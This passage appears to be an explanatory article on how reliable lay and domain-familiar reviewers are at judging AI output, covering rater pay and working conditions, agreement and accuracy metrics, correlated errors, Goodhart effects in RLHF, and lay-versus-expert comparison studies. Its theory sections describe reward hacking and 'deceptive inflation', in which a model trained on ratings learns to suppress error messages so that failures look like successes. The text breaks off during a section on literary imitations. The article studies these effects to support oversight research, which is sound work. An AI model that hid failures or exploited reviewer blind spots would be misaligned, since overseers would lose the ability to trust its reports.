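# How reliable non-expert reviewers are at evaluating AI systems

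## Who reviews AI systems, and how their reliability is measured

In non-expert review, people without specialist knowledge judge what AI systems produce. Developers use these judgements to measure a system, compare it with others and train it further. *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025) describes one such job at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers for Google's chatbot Gemini. A rater sees a prompt and two sample answers, checks whether the answers are true and cite accurate sources, chooses the one that better fits the guidelines, and marks any breach of them. One rater at first had 30 minutes per task, and later 15, to read, fact-check and score about 500 words per answer. Other raters then score the same answers. If the scores differ, the raters hold a "consensus meeting", where, according to one worker, the more forceful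 of the two bullies the other into changing their score.

The raters' scores match after the meeting, but the answer they settled on may still be wrong. Researchers therefore use different measurements for whether reviewers agree with each other and whether they are right.

### Lay, domain-familiar and expert reviewers

Non-expert reviewers are either lay or domain-familiar. A lay reviewer has no particular knowledge of the subject. Researchers often recruit lay reviewers through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. A domain-familiar reviewer knows the field, as a medical student or a general practitioner knows medicine, but is neither a specialist in the question nor trained in evaluation. An expert reviewer is a specialist in the question. The same person can be any of the three, depending on the question. A cardiologist is an expert when reviewing an answer about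 heart failure, domain-familiar when the answer is about eczema, and a lay reviewer when it is about contract law.

Knowing a field is also a different skill from evaluating answers about it. A doctor with twenty years of practice may never have used a scoring guide. Prolific sells the two skills separately, verifying "AI Taskers" for their ability at training and evaluation tasks and "Domain Experts" in subjects such as programming or healthcare. Professionals hired for their expertise do not always get much help learning to evaluate. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* quotes a freelance communications expert on a contract for a leading AI lab who found the onboarding steep and isolating. The expert's client soon cut the time allowed for each task.

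Studies define "expert" so differently that a comparison of experts with non-experts means little until the reader knows the definition. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to tell whether "they" was singular or plural. Online workers on Prolific who declared expertise in the English language scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. Local students scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The researchers suspect that Prolific's description of the expertise did not make clear that they meant linguistics. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, defined experts much more strictly. Its experts were professional translators and native Russian speakers with certified English, who had passed an editing test and an interview. A second tier of "assessors" had the language skills but did not have to be translators.

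Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling and rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers frequently state how researchers found their annotators and what expertise they had, but often omit the annotators' training, language proficiency, pay and how much they agreed with each other, especially when they were evaluating a model's output.

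### Why non-experts do so much of the work

Cost is the obvious reason to use non-expert reviewers. Prolific lets researchers pay ordinary participants as little as $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. At GlobalLogic, Bansal reports, wages start at $16 for generalist raters and $21 for "super raters", a group that includes small teams with specialised knowledge. Mercor, a company that places professionals with AI labs, pays $111 an hour on average and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article from September 2026. An hour of an average Mercor specialist costs about as much as nine hours at Prolific's recommended minimum, before fees. Specialist rates also vary widely between platforms. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for medicine and nursing was $180 an hour on one platform and $37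 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

Non-experts are also quick to recruit in large numbers. Prolific lists more than 200,000 participants, whereas Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the labs want three to four times as many specialists as the company can supply.

A better reason to use non-experts, where it applies, is that they resemble the people who will use the system. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for describing evaluations, has separate entries for expert evaluators and intended users. For a tutoring program aimed at students, for example, teachers would be the experts and students the intended users. Sometimes only the user can judge whether an answer is right, because it depends on their personal information. Turing, a contractor, has advertised for generalists who connect their own email, photos and calendar to Gemini and rate how well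 it retrieves things from them.

That argument does not apply to every question non-experts receive. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, GlobalLogic's raters learned in December 2024 that they could no longer skip prompts that required specialist knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters also judge style and format. That response is fair but incomplete, because one rater told Bansal that they had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject.

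Labs have hired many more specialists. Gold (2026) reported in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that Mercor paid its contractors more than $1 million a day in February 2026, and Dagens PS put the figure at over $4 million by September. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. In September 2025, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, laid off 500 people, said it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors, and promised ten times as many specialists (Entrepreneur, *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, 2025). But by June 2026 it had reportedly paused the specialist hiring (Miller, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, 2026).

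Researchers were debating whether cheap lay raters could replace experts before modern chatbots existed. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid $25.82 for 21,690 Mechanical Turk labels across five simple language tasks. They found that four lay raters together matched one expert, on average, at rating the emotions in headlines. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, got the opposite result on a harder task, where lay raters could not reproduce the experts' ranking of eight systems that summarised news. The lay raters ranked a baseline that only copied the opening sentences of the latest article first, while the experts ranked it sixth. Only two lay raters scored each summary, and neither saw the original articles, which may partly explain the result. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues found that professional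 translators ranked machine translation systems quite differently from crowd workers.

### Formats for recording a judgement

The simplest format is a verdict of correct or incorrect, which suits questions with a checkable answer and makes errors easy to count.

A rating scale allows for degrees. For *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled datasets in which people scored translations from 0 to 100, or rated from 1 to 5 how plausibly a line continued a conversation. But people use scales differently. When Gillick and Liu had summaries rated on a ten-point scale, individual lay raters' average scores ranged from 1.0 to 9.5, compared with 3.0 to 6.1 for experts, though many of the lay raters had scored only a few items.

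Asking reviewers to pick the better of two answers, as in the Gemini task, removes that problem but does not show whether either answer is any good. A reviewer's choices can also be circular. Gillick and Liu first tried this format and saw a single worker prefer summary *y* to *x*, *z* to *y*, and then *x* to *z*.

A scoring guide, or rubric, breaks the judgement into parts. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is the best-known example. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each entry in the guide as a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a mark for whether the answer met the criterion. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the guides for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation.

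A scoring guide leaves less to the reviewer's taste, but using one takes some practice. Some criteria describe faults, so an answer that avoids the fault must be marked "not met". The grading instruction in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) explains this rule at length. It also requires an answer to satisfy every part of a criterion that has several parts. A doctor who knew the medicine perfectly could still misapply either rule.

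### Reference labels and the false approval rate

Researchers check whether a reviewer is right by comparing the reviewer's verdict with a reference label, the verdict that the study treats as correct. The reference label may come from experts, from checking without a time limit, or from an automatic test, such as running a program to see whether it works. In *Beyond Prompts*, three professional translators annotated every segment. The researchers used two of the annotations as references and scored the third against each, which also shows how well one expert predicts another.

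Expert labels used as a reference can be wrong. Snow and colleagues asked ten lay raters which sense of "president" a sentence used. In one case, experts had labeled the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten raters rejected that label. Experts can also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared guide to score answers about mental health, and their scores agreed poorly.

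Given a reference label, the natural figure to report is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match it. Accuracy can flatter a careless reviewer. If 5 answers in 100 are wrong, someone who approves everything is 95% accurate and has caught nothing. The false approval rate picks out this failure. It is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as right:

false approval rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

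A reviewer who approves everything approves 100% of the wrong answers. Papers usually call this share the false positive rate, which can be confusing because some studies use "positive" to mean that the reviewer found an error, while others use it to mean that the reviewer approved the answer.

### Agreement, and why it is not accuracy

Inter-rater reliability is how far reviewers give the same scores to the same material. The raw percentage of matching verdicts overstates it, because two people who approve nearly everything will match most of the time even if they don't read the material. For example, if two reviewers see the same 100 answers and each flags 10 as wrong, but only 5 of those are the same, their verdicts match on 90% of the answers even though they agree on only 5 of the 15 that either of them flagged.

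| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First reviewer passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 answers, or 90%. Now suppose that each had flagged 10 answers at random. Both would flag a given answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the part of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually filled:

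κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree on everything, 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles more than two raters and missing scores. On a rating scale, it can count small differences between scores as smaller disagreements than large ones. Values well below 1 are common even on factual tasks. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people extract details from papers about how other researchers had run their annotation, alpha between the readers was 0.585.

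Neither number measures whether the reviewers are right. If a specialist finds that the wrong answers in the table are exactly the 15 that at least one reviewer flagged, each reviewer is 95% accurate and has missed 5 of the 15, a false approval rate of 33%, although kappa is only 0.44. Two other reviewers might both dislike clumsy prose and flag the same 10 badly worded but correct answers, while passing the 15 wrong ones. Their kappa would be a perfect 1, but their accuracy would be 75% and their false approval rate 100%. A similar problem is a real concern with lay raters, since those in Gillick and Liu's study had difficulty separating a summary's readability from its content.

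### Training on ratings, and models as judges

Errors in ratings matter more when developers use the ratings to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Jafari and colleagues outline it, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because training requires far more scores than people could supply. If raters consistently favour certain outputs for a bad reason, the reward model can learn the same preference.

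AI models can also be trained using expert grades. Alice Chiao, a doctor whom Gold interviewed, works for Mercor, whose specialists grade answers using a guide they wrote together. The model is then trained to produce answers that get good grades. Google, however, told Bansal that its contractors' ratings help measure its systems and do not directly affect its models.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores the outputs of other models. For HealthBench, it receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of met or not met. LLM judges can evaluate more outputs than any panel of doctors could. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 criteria. The researchers first tested this judge on 3,000 answers that physicians had already graded. It reached a macro-F1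 of 0.707, where 1 would mean that it matched the physicians on every verdict.

It is less clear whose judgement such a model reproduces. Bavaresco and colleagues compared 11 models, now two or more generations old, with human ratings from 20 datasets. On graded scores, every model agreed more closely with the non-experts than with the experts. The researchers speculate that models and non-experts both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. They also caution that a model and its human raters may agree only because they share a bias.

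## Theory: which reviewing errors cancel out and which can be exploited

Reviewers who make mistakes can still reach a reliable verdict together if their mistakes differ. Developers rely on this when they take the majority or average of several ratings of an answer. If the reviewers all make the same mistake, adding reviewers does not help, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to produce answers that cause that mistake.

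### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, which assumes that a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each member has the same probability *p*, above one half, of voting correctly. The votes are also independent, so knowing that one member is right does not help predict whether another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

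For a group of *n* people, the probability is

P(majority right) = the sum, over every *k* above *n*/2, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* members are right. For nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, the sum is 0.901. Each reviewer alone is wrong on three answers in ten, but the panel is wrong on only one in ten, because five of the nine seldom slip on the same answer.

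### Estimating error rates without reference labels

A majority vote gives a careless reviewer as much weight as a careful one. Weighting reviewers by their accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy normally requires reference labels. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate error rates from the ratings alone. Their intended use was patient records, where the true response may be unavailable.

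In their model, each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each label to items with each true label. The calculation starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the label most raters gave each item. It estimates every rater's table as if the guess were right, uses the tables to revise the guess, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

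A simplified case shows why this can work at all. Suppose that reviewers A, B and C are each as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If their errors are independent, each pair's agreement depends only on the two accuracies:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*_A − 1) × (2*p*_B − 1)

The values for the three pairs are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*p*_A − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 60% for C, without using any correct answers.

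The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which the three reviewers are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. The analyst cannot rule that out from agreement alone, and so has to assume that reviewers are mostly better than chance.

The method also requires independence, in a slightly different form from Condorcet's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states that the raters' responses must be independent given the true label. Under that assumption, two raters agree more often than chance only because both track the truth. If they agree because the same thing misled them, the method overestimates their accuracy.

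### Errors that reviewers share

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even when they work separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several common causes that link votes even in a secret ballot, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. Most of these apply to people who rate AI answers, who read the same answer under the same guidelines, often with the same time limit. If none of them knows the subject, they may all judge the answer by how confident or well written it is.

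Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. Adding jurors averages out individual misreadings of the evidence, but it doesn't correct for misleading evidence. For example, someone who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty" will expect the eleventh to get it wrong too, because the votes suggest that the evidence is misleading.

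The same thing can happen to the panel of nine. Suppose each reviewer is right on 80% of ordinary items but only 30% of items with a well-hidden flaw, and that reviewers' errors are independent within each kind of item. If 20% of the items have a hidden flaw, a single reviewer is still right 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of the time, as before, but the panel does much worse.

| | Ordinary items | Items with a hidden flaw | Overall, if 20% have a hidden flaw | Overall, if 50% have a hidden flaw |
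|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| Majority of nine | 98% | 10% | 80% | 54% |

Voting nearly eliminates errors on ordinary items but increases them on answers with a hidden flaw, which a single reviewer approves 70% of the time and the panel approves 90% of the time. Adding more reviewers barely helps. No panel exceeds 81% accuracy overall, and a very large one settles at 80%.

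The last column shows accuracy after the system under review changes so that half of its answers have a hidden flaw. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but a single reviewer's accuracy falls to 55% and the panel's to 54%, so the panel is now slightly less accurate than one reviewer.

Dawid and Skene's method would not reveal the problem. In the 20% case, two reviewers agree on 66% of items, and the formula above gives an estimated accuracy of 78%, when the true figure is 70%. Letting items differ in difficulty can improve a model's fit, but it cannot establish which answers are right. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) found that models which do so fit real ratings better than Dawid and Skene's. However, an item that fools most reviewers gets the same votes as a fairly easy item with the opposite answer, and only outside information can distinguish them.

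Researchers often express shared error as a number of effective votes. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, a panel of *n* reviewers carries about as much information as

*n*_eff = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. In the example, *ρ* is only 0.19 when 20% of items have a hidden flaw, and the nine reviewers are worth about 3.6.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLM judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would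 be expected with independent errors. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly worse than a plain majority.

By Kohli's rough estimate, human panels do better, with ten people worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That is probably too high, because the reference label was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. Any error that most people share therefore counted as correct.

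More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each right on 91% to 93% of items. These models made fewer mistakes than weaker models but shared a larger proportion of them. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

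Hossain and colleagues also caution that the number of effective votes does not predict how accurate a majority will be. When errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority gets less reliable. In the panel of nine, when the share of items with hidden flaws rises from 20% to 50%, *ρ* increases only from 0.19 to 0.25, but the majority's accuracy drops by 26 points.

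### Optimising against an imperfect score

A system's answers could shift towards hidden flaws by accident, but training on reviewers' scores gives them a reason to. Let *r*\*(*x*, *y*) be the true reward, meaning how good output *y* really is as a response to prompt *x*. Training uses a measured reward *r̃*(*x*, *y*) instead, which comes from ratings or a reward model. The two differ by an error *e*:

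*r̃*(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) + *e*(*x*, *y*)

The highest-scoring answers are usually both better than average and overrated by reviewers. Suppose that merit and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then, on average, be 2 points better than average and overrated by 2 points. Picking the top scorers still finds better answers, but their scores exaggerate how much better they are.

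Training on reviewers' scores can exploit their errors more than picking the highest-scoring answer does, because the model learns what earned the score. Independent errors have little effect on what it learns, because a reviewer who misreads one answer at random will probably not misread the next one like it, and with enough ratings the errors average out. But if reviewers share an error, such as consistently overrating answers with invented references, training rewards the model each time it invents references. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. A high score is weaker evidence of quality for these outputs than for those the model produced at the start of training.

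This is a case of Goodhart's law, though its usual wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, is too strong as a general statement. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results on what happens when outputs are selected very strongly for high scores. The outcome depends on whether merit or error has the heavier tail, which roughly means producing extreme values more often. If merit has the heavier tail, selection remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier, selection first stops helping and then does harm, so that outputs with higher scores are worse on average.

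*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this analysis to cases where merit and error are not independent. This matters for non-expert review because a well-hidden flaw both lowers an answer's merit and increases the reviewer's error in the answer's favour.

Developers therefore have to decide how far to optimise. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who optimised models harder and harder against a reward model and found that true performance eventually got worse. They measured true performance with a second, fixed reward model that stood in for people, so the result does not transfer directly to human judgement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfectly specified reward causes a catastrophe, but that an agent with tightly constrained capabilities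 can use such a reward to improve on present performance. Developers cannot find the safe stopping point by watching the measured reward, which may keep rising after the true reward has started to fall.

A second example shows how this can look to a developer who sees only approvals. A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 500 are right. Reviewers approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. After training, the model is still right half the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and reviewers now approve 65% of them.

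| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Wrong answers approved | 200 of 500 | 325 of 500 |
| All answers approved | 60% | 72.5% |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 67% | 55% |

The approval rate has gone up by 12.5 points even though the model is no more accurate. An approved answer is now only slightly more likely to be right than an answer picked at random. Experiments with models trained on human approval, described in a later section, have measured increases in false approval.

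### Reviewers who see only part of what the system did

In the cases so far, reviewers could see the whole answer. But many AI systems now act as agents that browse websites, run programs and edit files, and a reviewer may see only a summary or log of what the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does in that situation.

They assume that the AI sees everything and the reviewer sees only certain observations. The same events always produce the same observations, although different events may look alike. From the observations, the reviewer forms a belief about what happened, expressed as probabilities, and works out how good the outcome is on average under that belief. Given two observed runs, the reviewer usually prefers the one that seems better:

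P(prefers run 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*β* × (apparent value of run 1 − apparent value of run 2)))

A larger *β* means a more consistent reviewer. This assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is generous, since real people make worse mistakes than occasionally choosing the slightly inferior option. The training process treats the reviewer's choices as if they were based on everything that happened.

An AI's policy, π, is its way of acting. *J*(π) is the true value of what the policy does, on average, and *J*_obs(π) is the value it appears to have. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest *J*_obs, even if another policy has a higher *J*.

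To describe what goes wrong, they split the reviewer's errors into two averages. *E*⁺ is how much the reviewer overestimates the AI's work, counting only the runs that look better than they are. *E*⁻ is how much the reviewer underestimates it, counting only the runs that look worse. By definition,

*J*_obs(π) − *J*(π) = *E*⁺(π) − *E*⁻(π)

Now compare the policy that looks best with the one that really is best, assuming that neither policy is both. The first has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J*, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, which can happen in only two ways: *E*⁺ has gone up or *E*⁻ has gone down. (Both may happen together.)

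If *E*⁺ has gone up, the AI looks better than the best policy partly because the reviewer overestimates it more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In their example, an AI has to install some graphics software, and the reviewer reads only the log. The AI can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't show it, and the reviewer has to guess whether the AI hid a failure or never tried. A reviewer who rarely suspects a hidden failure will rate this log above one that shows an error, and RLHF will train the AI to suppress error messages.

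If *E*⁻ has gone down, the AI has done worse work to avoid being underrated, which the paper calls overjustification. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. The AI can instead produce a detailed log that proves the installation worked but that the reviewer would rather not read. A reviewer who suspects that no message means the AI skipped the job will reward the log anyway. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious is therefore not a complete solution, because it can replace hidden failures with unwanted displays of effort.

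One remedy is to model what the reviewer can see and interpret the ratings accordingly, but this can fail even with perfect knowledge of the reviewer's beliefs. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. The reviewer's choices show only the average value of the two cases, and some ways of dividing up that average would still reward suppression. In the second example, the choices are enough to infer what the reviewer wants. When this is possible, small mistakes about the reviewer's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the reviewer's values. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the reviewer's limited view found it three times, one of which the researchers attributed to luck.

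The theorem describes only the best possible policy under the learned reward, with unlimited data. It gives no estimate of how often real training reaches that policy or how large the loss would be. It covers a single reviewer with fixed values who has beliefs about everything that might have happened, which is unrealistic for a complex task. Observations in the model depend only on the state of the environment, so the AI never reports on its own work. Chatbots and agents routinely do, which gives them another way to mislead reviewers. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the reviewer's estimate, and the proof does not require the AI to intend anything.

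### Extensions of the partial-observation result

The original theory deals with missing information, but lay reviewers often have all the information and find it too hard to judge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) covers both cases by replacing beliefs about complete sequences of events with beliefs about features, such as whether a proof is correct. In this model, an output's true value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the reviewer cares about it. The reviewer's rating is a sum with the same weights, but it uses the features the reviewer believes are present. Someone who reads every line of a faulty proof and thinks it is correct will therefore rate it as a correct proof. That rating accurately reflects the reviewer's values but is not reliable evidence about the proof.

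If developers knew what the reviewer believed had happened, they could credit the rating to those believed events. Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the reviewer's values when the possible observations produce beliefs varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Because nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about, Lang and Forré suggest building an approximate model of the reviewer's beliefs from an AI model's internal representations, but they have not tested this.

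*RLHS* (2025) points to an error that neither theory covers. A user may fully understand an answer and still mispredict what will happen after acting on it. For example, someone who rates shopping advice before the product arrives is relying on a prediction of how the purchase will turn out.

Another approach is to have a second AI examine the full record, which the reviewer does not see. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a monitor to find deception in the record and use a separate verifier to check its accusations. They prove that the resulting equilibrium is free of deception if the verifier's errors are too small to make a false report score better than a true one and the penalties outweigh what the AI gains by deceiving.

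## Lay raters and experts scoring the same material

To find out how often lay reviewers make the same mistake and what causes it, researchers have had lay people and experts score the same medical answers, supportive conversations and literary fiction. The lay raters' scores differed from the experts' in all three areas, but only in medicine is it fairly clear that the lay raters were wrong.

### Medical answers

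In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions and physicians' answers from HealthTap, a website where the public can ask physicians questions. They then had the language model GPT-3 write a second answer to each question. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025.

Four general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes (3 points), maybe (2) or no (1). Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high in accuracy, and the rest as low. By that rule, 56% of the answers were high in accuracy.

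The lay raters read answers drawn from three sets of 30: doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers. The researchers recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments, and each person read ten randomly chosen answers. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right.

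In the second experiment, the raters did not know where the answers came from. They said whether each answer was valid, then rated it from 1 to 5 on several other qualities. They also imagined being the patient and rated how likely they would be to act on the answer.

| Average lay rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share saying yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
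| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The raters called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, only 8 percentage points below the rate for the high-accuracy answers. They also scored the low-accuracy answers slightly higher than the doctors' answers in every row of the table, but only the difference in understanding was statistically significant.

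In the study summarized in MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, people who imagined having a medical problem said they would follow low-accuracy AI advice about as readily as a doctor's. They were also about equally willing to seek medical attention after all three kinds of answer, but the study did not establish when that attention would have been unnecessary. The summary, which comes from the institute where most of the researchers worked, makes a stronger claim than these ratings support. It describes a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention.

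Some of the low-accuracy answers may not have been wrong, so the 87% is not necessarily a false approval rate. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes" gets 9 points, which puts it in the low group. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. When six other physicians rated AI answers and doctors' answers to the same 150 questions without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower.

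The doctors' answers were also a fairly weak standard of comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors on such forums tend to volunteer their answers and may not be giving their best. One person with constant headaches after a brain injury asked how to diagnose a particular kind of nerve pain. The doctor repeated the question and recommended seeing a primary care physician or a paediatric neurologist. GPT-3 listed the examinations and scans that doctors use to make the diagnosis. A lay rater could reasonably find GPT-3's answer more complete.

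In other cases the AI's answer is fluent but unhelpful. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader unfamiliar with the condition would find little to object to in GPT-3's answer.

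GPT-3 is several generations old, so the 44% figure can't be used to estimate how often current models get medical questions wrong. Shekar and colleagues expect lay people to keep having trouble judging AI answers, because newer models can also produce convincing misinformation. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Most raters were between 18 and 49, and none had a personal stake in the answers.

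### Empathy in supportive conversations

Experts can disagree about empathy even when they read the same words. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how well experts agreed with each other and used that agreement as the benchmark for all other raters.

The study used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one side describes a personal problem and the other offers support. People wrote all the supportive replies, so the results are evidence about raters, not about AI output.

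Each dataset has its own questions, 21 in total. Some ask about visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice. Others ask for a guess about feelings, such as how far a reply would make the other person feel understood. The three experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three also co-wrote the paper. Crowdworkers gave the lay scores, with between one and 11 scoring each conversation.

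The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between scores much more than small ones. Across the 21 questions, the median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts.

The crowdworkers were also more lenient. Their average scores were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. Three of the 21 ask about faults, such as dismissing the other person's emotions, so a high score on those is a criticism. Even without those three, the crowdworkers were more generous on at least 15 questions.

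In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive, because it treats a personal misfortune as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker agreed, but three others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a dismissive reply, at least one crowdworker thought it was validating or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Some conversations had many more crowdworkers than experts, which made a stray opinion among the crowdworkers more likely, but the median was three of each.

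Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well, while experts judged what the supporters wrote. They also mention that crowdworkers may have put in less effort and had not studied the theories behind the questions. The study cannot separate these explanations. Averaging the scores of several crowdworkers did not close the gap between them and the experts, as one would expect if most crowdworkers were lenient for the same reason.

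The researchers also had language models score the conversations. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), the models did almost as well as the experts and much better than the non-experts. But the models' instructions included three examples with experts' scores, so better instructions might also have helped some of the crowdworkers.

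### Imitations of literary authors

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared lay and expert judgements of short literary passages. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of creative writing master's programmes at leading American universities, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. For each passage, the writers had 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain.

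Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same material as a prompt. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

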